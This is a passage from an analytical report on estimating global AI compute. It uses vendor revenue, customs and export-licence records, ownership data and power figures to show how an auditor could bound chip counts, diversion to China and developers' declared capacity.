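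Epoch AI's other figures imply a rough total of about 32 million H100e by the end of June 2026. Its January table adds up to about 12.6 million by the end of June 2025, or 12.2 million after the Trainium correction, and total capacity then grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This estimate combines two editions of the data, so later changes to the models could shift it by a million or more.

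New capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 came into wide use. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Customers may also have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

These totals can help to interpret a developer's claim. In July 2025, Elon Musk said xAI would have 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, which might have meant single GPUs or modules of two. Epoch AI's model estimates that 1.37 million Blackwell GPUs had been sold worldwide by the end of June. If Musk meant modules, his order would have been for 1.1 million GPUs, equal to 80% of that total. An auditor could not rule out either reading if the chips were still to be delivered, but could reject a claim that xAI already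 had 1.1 million.

### What audited accounts leave out

A listed company would find it difficult to omit large sums from its annual revenue, because auditors check the figure and managers can be prosecuted for falsifying it. The 160,000 H100s in the earlier training example would have cost about $4.5 billion at the 2024 price, too much for Nvidia to leave out of its accounts unnoticed. But that is only 4.4% of its compute revenue for the fiscal year, well within the error caused by uncertain prices. An estimate based on correct accounts could therefore still miss enough chips for one of the largest training runs.

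Vendors rarely include unit counts in their accounts, though the Chinese designer Cambricon does. Comments on earnings calls about each chip model's share are not audited in the same way as annual revenue. Accounting rules determine when a sale counts, so a vendor's revenue may not yet include chips it has shipped.

Chips that a company makes for itself produce no sales revenue. Google's spending on TPUs is visible only because Broadcom is a separate listed company. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, probably mostly weak older models, and Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI leaves out both companies' chips, along with those of Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks that all the designers it omits together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. With a world total of 20 million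 H100e, that could be up to about 2 million.

Revenue figures also provide little information about who uses the chips or where. Nvidia sells many of its GPUs to companies that build them into servers and then sell the servers. Even a complete list of Nvidia's customers would therefore include many firms that never run the chips themselves, and the invoice address may not be in the country where the servers end up.

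## Tracing shipments through customs and export-licence records

When goods cross a border, the importer or exporter files a customs declaration stating what the goods are, what they weigh and are worth, where they came from or are going, and which companies are sending and receiving them. Statistical offices add up the declarations and publish monthly totals by product type and trading partner. These totals cover nearly all legal trade but omit company names. For some countries, including Vietnam and India, commercial data firms also sell records of individual shipments, which can identify the companies and even the chip model.

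### Tariff codes for chips, boards and servers

Customs offices around the world classify goods with the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System (HS). AI hardware can fall under at least four of these codes.

| Code | Category | AI hardware it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
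| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards that carry AI chips | Motherboards and memory modules |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator cards and modules | Ordinary graphics and sound cards |

None of these categories depends on a chip's speed or purpose. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and puts world imports under it at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue for roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, less than a sixth of that.

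The same code also misses AI chips that cross the border inside servers. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the US think tank AEI, finds that domestic production and reported imports account for only about half of US chip use, counting chips of all kinds. Many of the other chips probably enter the country inside finished products.

The Federal Reserve's note of February 2026 uses the other three codes. World imports under them averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022 and reached $50 billion in July 2025. If trade in ordinary computers had stayed at its 2022 level, AI hardware would account for about $27 billion of the July figure. But ordinary trade fluctuates too, and in February 2023 the total for all three codes was only $16 billion. Federal Reserve staff warn that their measure could be too high, because it includes other products, or too low, because some AI hardware is recorded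 under other codes.

Countries can add digits to make the codes more specific. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for everything else. His category covers all goods used to build and run AI infrastructure, so these figures are better for measuring the size of the AI boom than for counting chips.

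### From declared value to a number of chips

To estimate how many chips a shipment contains, an analyst divides its declared value by a price, as with a vendor's revenue. For servers, that price has to include each chip's share of the rest of the machine:

chips = declared value × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per chip, including its share of the server

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The table below converts this sum into a number of chips using the central 2024 prices from the revenue estimates, and assumes the 38% mark-up for H100 servers also applies to Blackwell servers.

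| Assumed contents | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose H100s | $28,200 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| H100 servers | $38,900 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Blackwell servers | $51,300 | 37,000 | 91,000 |
| H100 servers for half the value, ordinary computers for the rest | $38,900 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The same export figure could therefore represent anything from 24,000 to 91,000 H100e, a much wider range than estimates from Nvidia's revenue give.

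Weight can narrow the range. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so at $311,000 it is worth about $2,400 per kg. An ordinary server that costs $15,000 and weighs 30 kg is worth $500 per kg. If a month's shipments averaged $1,450 per kg, a mixture of the two would be half AI servers by weight and 83% by value. The estimate is reliable only if exporters declare weights and values honestly.

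### Where AI compute has gone since 2022

Epoch AI uses customs data to track AI chip shipments worldwide in its AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database released in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The explorer uses Taiwan's exports as a starting point because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone holds over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China"). Those exports don't include the chips that China makes for itself, so Epoch AI adds data on China's domestic production. An estimate of where chips ended up also has to subtract each country's re-exports, since a country that assembles servers for others imports many chips that it does not keep.

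The American share rose from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the explorer's figures as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. Weighting these shares by the growth in Epoch AI's estimates of world capacity gives about 72% for the whole period, so the explorer is consistent with the sales data, though both could share the same errors.

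China received about 18% of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power, according to 何, who attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. The average chip in China would then have about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Smuggling makes China's share of world compute especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. The median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100e, 10% of the 20 million in the world at the time. Across the range of smuggling estimates, the share would run from about 8% to about 15%. Any additional chips in China would have to come out of other countries' shares.

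The Federal Reserve's trade data show a much smaller American lead. From January to July 2025, the United States accounted for 40% of world imports under the three codes, while China and Hong Kong together accounted for 25%. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's shares comes from ordinary computers. Subtracting each country's 2022 average raises the American share to 52%, and that of China and Hong Kong only to 26%.

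The Federal Reserve also counts all imports, including goods that a country later re-exports, and measures them in dollars instead of computing power. In 2024, Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100e for the H20, almost three times the price of an H100. Dollar shares therefore exaggerate how much compute China received. Epoch AI's shares are the better guide to where compute is located, because they measure compute and aim to count each chip once.

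### Servers assembled in a third country

Many AI servers reach the United States from Mexico, where manufacturers assemble them from imported parts. Waugh identifies Mexico as a key market for imports and exports of AI-related products. In the Federal Reserve's data, Mexico's imports under the three codes and its exports to the United States both roughly doubled between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025.

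Suppose Taiwan sends Mexico boards with 1,000 H100s, worth $28.2 million, and a factory there builds them into servers worth $38.9 million for an American buyer. World import statistics will show $67.1 million of trade because they count the boards twice, first on their own and then as part of the servers. An analyst who divided that total by the server price per chip would get about 1,700 chips.

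Subtracting exports from imports solves the problem only if the analyst counts chips rather than dollars. Mexico imports 1,000 chips and exports 1,000, so its balance in chips is zero, but its balance in dollars is −$10.7 million because assembly added value.

Shipping through Hong Kong causes double counting even when nobody changes the product. AEI points out that UN trade data treat Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a chip sent to the mainland through Hong Kong counts as an export twice.

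### Goods billed in Singapore

In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore, based on where it billed customers. Nvidia also reported that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that goods shipped there accounted for less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion of the products billed in Singapore therefore went elsewhere. An auditor who used the billing figures to locate chips would assign Singapore at least nine times as much hardware as Nvidia shipped there.

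Many of those goods never entered Singapore, so its customs data would not show where they went. The auditor needs records from the places that sent and received them. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes trade data in which Nvidia's Singapore branch supplied A100s to Vietnam by way of Taiwan. It also traces six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies.

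### When the two sides disagree

The Federal Reserve compared both sides' records of trade between Taiwan and the United States. Its monthly figures add up to the following totals for 2024:

| Code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $6.7 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
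| Total | $47.6 billion | $54.5 billion |

The figures for 8471.50 match almost exactly, but Taiwanese exporters seem to use "other computer units" for many goods that American importers declare as "parts". An auditor who checked only 8471.80 might think that almost four-fifths of the goods had disappeared on the way. Adding the codes together reduces the gap to $6.9 billion, with Taiwan's total 15% higher than the American one. Freight costs cannot explain the remaining gap, because they would only raise the importer's figure. American importers may have used a fourth code for some of the goods.

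Even the agreement on 8471.50 did not last. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under that code, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports. Taiwan's figure for parts rose almost fivefold in the same month, so exporters had probably changed how they classified some servers or boards.

Malaysia's trade with China shows a much larger mismatch. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap would appear if smugglers hid the shipments' destination from Malaysian officials. US controls give them a reason to do so, but less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs.

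Mismatches can also have innocent causes. China generally records where imports were made, while an exporting country records their expected destination. If a Malaysian factory sent servers to a Hong Kong trader who sold them on the mainland, Malaysia could correctly record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. An auditor should therefore add Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong to its exports to the mainland before treating the whole difference as suspicious. Even then, the customs code for servers would not show how many contained restricted chips.

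### Missing and blurred detail

The UN's trade database records Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" rather than by name. An auditor can obtain the missing detail from Taiwan's own statistics, as the Federal Reserve did for its comparison.

Company names are harder to find. The United States releases shipping manifests for cargo that arrives by sea, although importers can ask it to withhold their names. It does not release manifests for air cargo, and expensive, urgently needed servers often travel by air. The public can see that the country imported $24.3 billion of goods under the Federal Reserve's three codes in July 2025, but not which companies received most of the AI servers.

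### Chips named in procurement and shipping records

When records of individual purchases and shipments list a chip by name, researchers don't have to rely on broad tariff codes to identify it. In a September 2026 study, the Washington research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to find restricted Nvidia chips.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 such chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, which is within the price range for an H100. The buyers included the chips in multimillion-dollar contracts for other equipment and used suppliers without the proper credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

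C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the goods included A100s, H100s and graphics chips based on Nvidia's AD102 design. Some shipments had suspiciously round values. Some of the most valuable had no entry for weight or freight, so an analyst could not check them by value per kilogram.

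At $28,200 each, $13.4 million would buy about 475 H100s. Adding the 56 chips from the procurement records gives about 530, which is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, is more than 500 times as large.

These numbers are compatible. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, and its procurement search covered about six months of government records. Private companies, unlike public universities, do not have to publish their purchases, and a smuggler can describe an AI server simply as a computer. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips". Epoch AI uses a broader range of evidence for its smuggling estimate, including public indictments. The C4ADS study also reports that one Singapore company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between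 2022 and 2025.

The C4ADS study is good evidence that particular routes exist but poor evidence of how many chips pass along them, so scaling up from its sample would be unwise. According to Tom's Hardware, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025. If all of that trade is part of the $13.4 million the study found over three years, the total would have been less than $5 million without that day's records.

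### Export licences and the chips approved for China

A US export licence includes details missing from customs totals, such as the buyer and the quantity the exporter may ship. The government normally keeps licences confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. A January 2026 rule had allowed officials to consider such sales case by case.

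Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications by 11 May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Those four companies account for 31% of the approved chips.

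An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as slightly more, so the approvals cover at least 880,000 H100e. That is almost twice the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally from foreign vendors. An auditor who counted the approvals as imports would increase ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips in China by about half.

Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. Reuters reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, according to Outlook India. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, so a US licence does not guarantee an order.

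Unused licences were common before this release. The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms in early* (2023) reports Commerce officials as saying that licences usually remain valid for four years and that companies do not fully use many of them. Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reports an earlier statement that around half of licences were used. Applying that proportion to the H200 approvals would give 440,000 chips, but the figure covers licences for all kinds of goods, so it cannot predict how many chips a particular buyer will take.

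The Chinese foundry SMIC is an extreme example of approved licences exceeding likely purchases. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, but SMIC's revenue in 2021 was only about $5.4 billion. To use all the licences within four years, SMIC would have had to spend almost twice that revenue every year on licensed goods.

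Licence applications are an even weaker guide to actual trade, because companies can request more chips than they expect to receive and two suppliers can apply to serve the same customer. The 3.4 million chips companies asked to ship equal 85% of the four million Hopper chips Nvidia said it had sold outside China by October 2025.

Licence records can still put an upper limit on how many of these chips China imported legally. If China declared receiving a million H200s and MI325Xs through licensed sales by 11 May 2026, an auditor could reject the claim, because Washington had approved only 879,868. A claim of 500,000 would be within the limit, but the auditor would need delivery records to confirm it.

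## Assigning chips to owners and users

Total world chip sales are far too large to test one developer's declaration. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 at only 10 to 15%, so OpenAI could have declared twice its real capacity and still been far below the total. An auditor needs to know which companies bought the chips and which ones use them.

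Vendors rarely disclose who owns or uses their chips. Nvidia reports revenue shares for its largest direct customers in its filings without naming them. In its latest annual report, it says only that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud services. That company is very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

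### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its largest customers

Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the chips starts with Nvidia's comments on how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers.

| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Nvidia's description of the customers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45% | Cloud service providers |
| January 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers |
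| April 2025 | Just under 50% | Large cloud service providers |
| July 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers |

Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as the cloud providers. "Hyperscalers", the usual name for the companies with the largest data centres, also includes Meta. The last row therefore shows a fall in the big customers' share, because five companies together reached the same figure that four had reached six months before.

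Epoch AI splits this revenue between the companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia. Bloomberg's percentages are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips, so Epoch AI divides them by 0.88, the data-centre share of that revenue in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same share, 2025 |
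|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' figures mostly end in 2024 or January 2025. For 2025, Epoch AI adjusts the shares until they fit both Nvidia's comments and the companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment as well as chips.

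Large customers also pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers for 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies do, so each dollar of their spending represents more chips than average:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − hyperscalers' share × discount) ÷ (1 − discount)

With a share of 50%, this gives 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by that factor.

### Testing Meta's share against its spending

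Meta relies mostly on Nvidia for AI chips, so its capital spending is a useful check. The table below gives a rough version using the companies' published accounts. Nvidia's financial year ends a month after Meta's.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $115 billion | $194 billion |
| Meta's capital spending | $39 billion | $72 billion |
| Part of Meta's spending that goes to Nvidia if Meta's share is 11% | 32% | 30% |
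| The same if Meta's share is 13% | – | 35% |

Meta's spending grew by about 85% and Nvidia's revenue by 69%. If Meta had remained 11% of Nvidia's business, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's budget in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI considers this unlikely, so it raises Meta's share to about 13%.

The case for the increase is weak. Meta may have spent more on land and buildings that year. Epoch AI's second model, which estimates purchases of Nvidia hardware from capital spending, gives about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check rules out large errors, since a share of 25% would have taken two-thirds of Meta's budget, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 11% from 13%. Those two percentage points amount to about 130,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025 alone, going by Epoch AI's figures for Oracle.

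Epoch AI has less evidence for Oracle's own share. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, which would imply a share of about 6%. Epoch AI uses 7 to 8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of the money on computing equipment. That share comes to just over 500,000 H100e in those three quarters. About half would have gone to Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, which had roughly 250,000 H100e by September. That split is plausible because Oracle has several other customers.

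### The remaining owners

Chips that cloud companies design themselves have been simple to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. This will change for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them through Broadcom. If Broadcom delivers a gigawatt of them in 2026, Anthropic will own about 600,000.

On these assumptions, Google held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

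Epoch AI subtracts the named owners' chips from total sales and calls the remainder "Other". Much of it probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. When Epoch AI published the dataset in April 2026, it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so they appeared under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Epoch AI (2026) corrected the error nine days later, which brought the total back into line with its sales data. A regulator that only adds up companies' declarations could not find such an error by comparing totals, because it has no second total.

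### From owner to user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that five developers had for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Interval relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and DeepMind's assumed share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | −36% to +61% |
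| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and the lab's assumed share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Capacity of two known sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | −8% to +24% |

The estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide, assuming installation takes three months. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips are at two sites that its parent company, SpaceX, has described in detail. The dataset's announcement gives a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000.

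Epoch AI starts its estimate for OpenAI with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. It assumes a 90% chance that this figure covers only computing equipment and a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other losses. It then divides the power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to recent sales, allowing for the time needed to install the chips.

DeepMind's estimate depends on how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's chips were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

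5.0 million × 69% × (50% × 35% + 50% × 57%) = 1.6 million H100e

Only the even split comes from Google. The two DeepMind percentages involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork". The share of Meta's chips used by its lab is similarly uncertain, because Meta also uses large numbers of chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show and does not publish the split.

Estimates of Anthropic's compute conflict. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, and applying that percentage to OpenAI's compute would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e. Two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e alone, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. The higher estimate is therefore more likely, even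 though it comes from a competitor.

### Chips that two companies declare, or none

Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The Colossus 1 chips are the ones Elon Musk said were training Grok in July 2025, so an auditor who added his figure to a later one from Anthropic would count them twice.

The size of Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is not public, but it can be estimated from the price. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, also about 280,000 H100e. At Google's price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, which would put roughly 100,000 of them in Colossus 2. The contracts may differ in other ways, so this estimate is rough.

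Rental chains can be longer. Microsoft sells cloud computing, but it also rents more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips from the neocloud Nebius, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips*. If Microsoft rented them on to a developer, Nebius, Microsoft and the developer could all include them in their totals.

A chip can also be missing from every developer's total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI neither pays for that compute nor controls it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave it out. This compute could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or over 400,000 H100e, and Microsoft publishes no separate figure for it. Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies run its models for their customers, so reports of its spending probably include these chips. Developers' declarations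 can therefore differ in whether they count this activity, and an auditor comparing the two developers has to ask each about it.

### Chips that a company rents abroad

When a company rents chips abroad, the chips and their user are in different countries. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 20,000 H100s in Malaysia from an American cloud company. Malaysian customs records the import, Nvidia's revenue includes the sale to the American company, and the Chinese developer sends its data over the internet. The chips appear in no Chinese import record, although a Chinese company may be their only user.

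Such rentals were legal under US export controls as of early 2026. Oracle's customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Oracle reportedly serves Chinese companies from data centres outside China.

Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company and does not track their location, so in this example it would count all 20,000 as American. This choice considerably affects China's share of world compute. Chinese companies officially own about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or about 5%. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.0 million rented abroad raises the share to about 13%. A total for Chinese territory should exclude the rented chips, but if ByteDance declares the compute it uses, it should include the ones it rents.

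### Chips waiting for power

Owners cannot run every chip they have bought. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters before chips start operating. Using this assumption rather than a count, it estimates that 69% of Google's chips (interval 55 to 88%) and 74% of Meta's (62 to 91%) were operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence on delays. The best evidence comes from CoreWeave, which reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

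More recent reports describe longer waits. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks before its sites were ready, and then about $3 billion a month. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reported this, citing internal emails seen by Business Insider. Each rack holds 72 chips. At TechRadar's estimate of about $3 million a rack, $5 billion would buy 120,000 chips, or 300,000 H100e. That is almost twice the compute of the 160,000 H100s in the earlier training example, and running the chips would take up to about 240 megawatts.

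The emails do not show how many of these chips sat idle, or for how long. Amazon said that keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed is good practice. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that the company also denied lacking a general deployment plan, although according to one email, at least one team had no clear path for moving racks into data centres.

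Infobae also cites Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry are in storage or without power. Even the lower figure exceeds Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. An idle stock that large is hard to believe, because customers could not keep buying chips at this rate for long without running them.

Construction delays could still increase the backlog. ServerNews' *У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) ("Microsoft's neocloud partners face delays building AI data centres") reports that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 may slip to 2027 or later. An auditor who applied a delay measured at CoreWeave in late 2025 to another company in late 2026 could therefore underestimate how many idle chips that company has.

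### Checking chip counts against power

CoreWeave is unusually easy to check because it has published both chip counts and power. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 758,000 to 805,000). Including chips waiting for power, it owned 852,000 H100e, so about 8% were idle.

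The estimate implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. Epoch AI also multiplies CoreWeave's power by the compute per megawatt at the Abilene site, which gives 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI treats the two results as agreeing. The second is only 6% lower, but it is below the first estimate's interval. That interval is probably too narrow, because the model assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers.

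Microsoft's power figures and chip counts are much further apart. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that the *Guardian*, citing internal documents, put the company's installed AI chips at about 2.2 million in August 2026, and that Microsoft rejected the finding. Microsoft had claimed 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024 and appeared to have added another 5 since. Xataka's *Los hiperescaladores tienen miles de chips de IA* (2026) reports that 10 gigawatts would mean 6.4 million GPUs, almost three times the number in the documents.

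Most of this gap could come from treating all of Microsoft's capacity as AI capacity. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, thinks Microsoft's AI capacity in 2024 may have been nearer 1.2 gigawatts, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Adding 5 gigawatts would then imply about 4 million chips. Ren also notes that a site with announced electrical capacity may not be ready to run chips. Microsoft said the calculations used wrong assumptions but did not say which.

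Comparing counts of Blackwell chips avoids having to convert power figures. The documents show fewer than 500,000 installed at Microsoft. Nvidia had sold three million outside China by October 2025, and the 21% share that Epoch AI attributes to Microsoft would give it 630,000 of those, before any later purchases. Either Microsoft's share of Blackwells was well below 21%, or many of its chips were not yet installed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that it may have chips in storage without powered sites to put them in, which supports the second explanation. An auditor would need Microsoft's delivery records to decide between the two explanations.

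### How tightly a claim can be bounded

OpenAI's claim of 1.9 gigawatts is the best available test because it can be checked against a second estimate that does not use the company's power figures. Epoch AI's model converts the claim to 1.74 million H100e. Its alternative model starts with the $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025, estimates the rate of spending at the end of 2025, and divides it by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100e, only 6% lower.

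The agreement is closer than the method can guarantee. The spending estimate has a 90% interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million H100e, or about 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts at the same compute per megawatt. Checking against reported spending would therefore have exposed a claim of 4 gigawatts but not one of 2.5 gigawatts, which would have overstated OpenAI's capacity by almost a third if 1.9 gigawatts is correct. The spending figures also come from press reports, not audited accounts. The estimates for 2024 agree less well, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

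## Estimating how many chips were diverted

Customs and licence records omit most chips smuggled into China. Diversion leaves the world total unchanged but puts chips in the wrong national account. If a Malaysian company imports 1,000 chips and secretly sends them to China, Malaysia's balance is 1,000 too high and China's 1,000 too low. An auditor can therefore look for extra chips in China or for missing chips in the country that imported them.

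Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* describes one such transfer, which Bloomberg uncovered in November 2026. A company had offered a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan. The rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, which require a US licence to ship to China. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, then traced the equipment to its late 2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji* ("Taiwanese trace Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre"). Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. An auditor would correct the balances by moving 72 GPUs from Malaysia's to China's.

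National totals are far too rough to reveal an error of that size. Even Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, 660,000 H100e, is about 3% of the world's compute, and estimates of chip sales can be wrong by more than that. Analysts therefore start with individual companies and criminal cases.

### Megaspeed's unexplained GPUs

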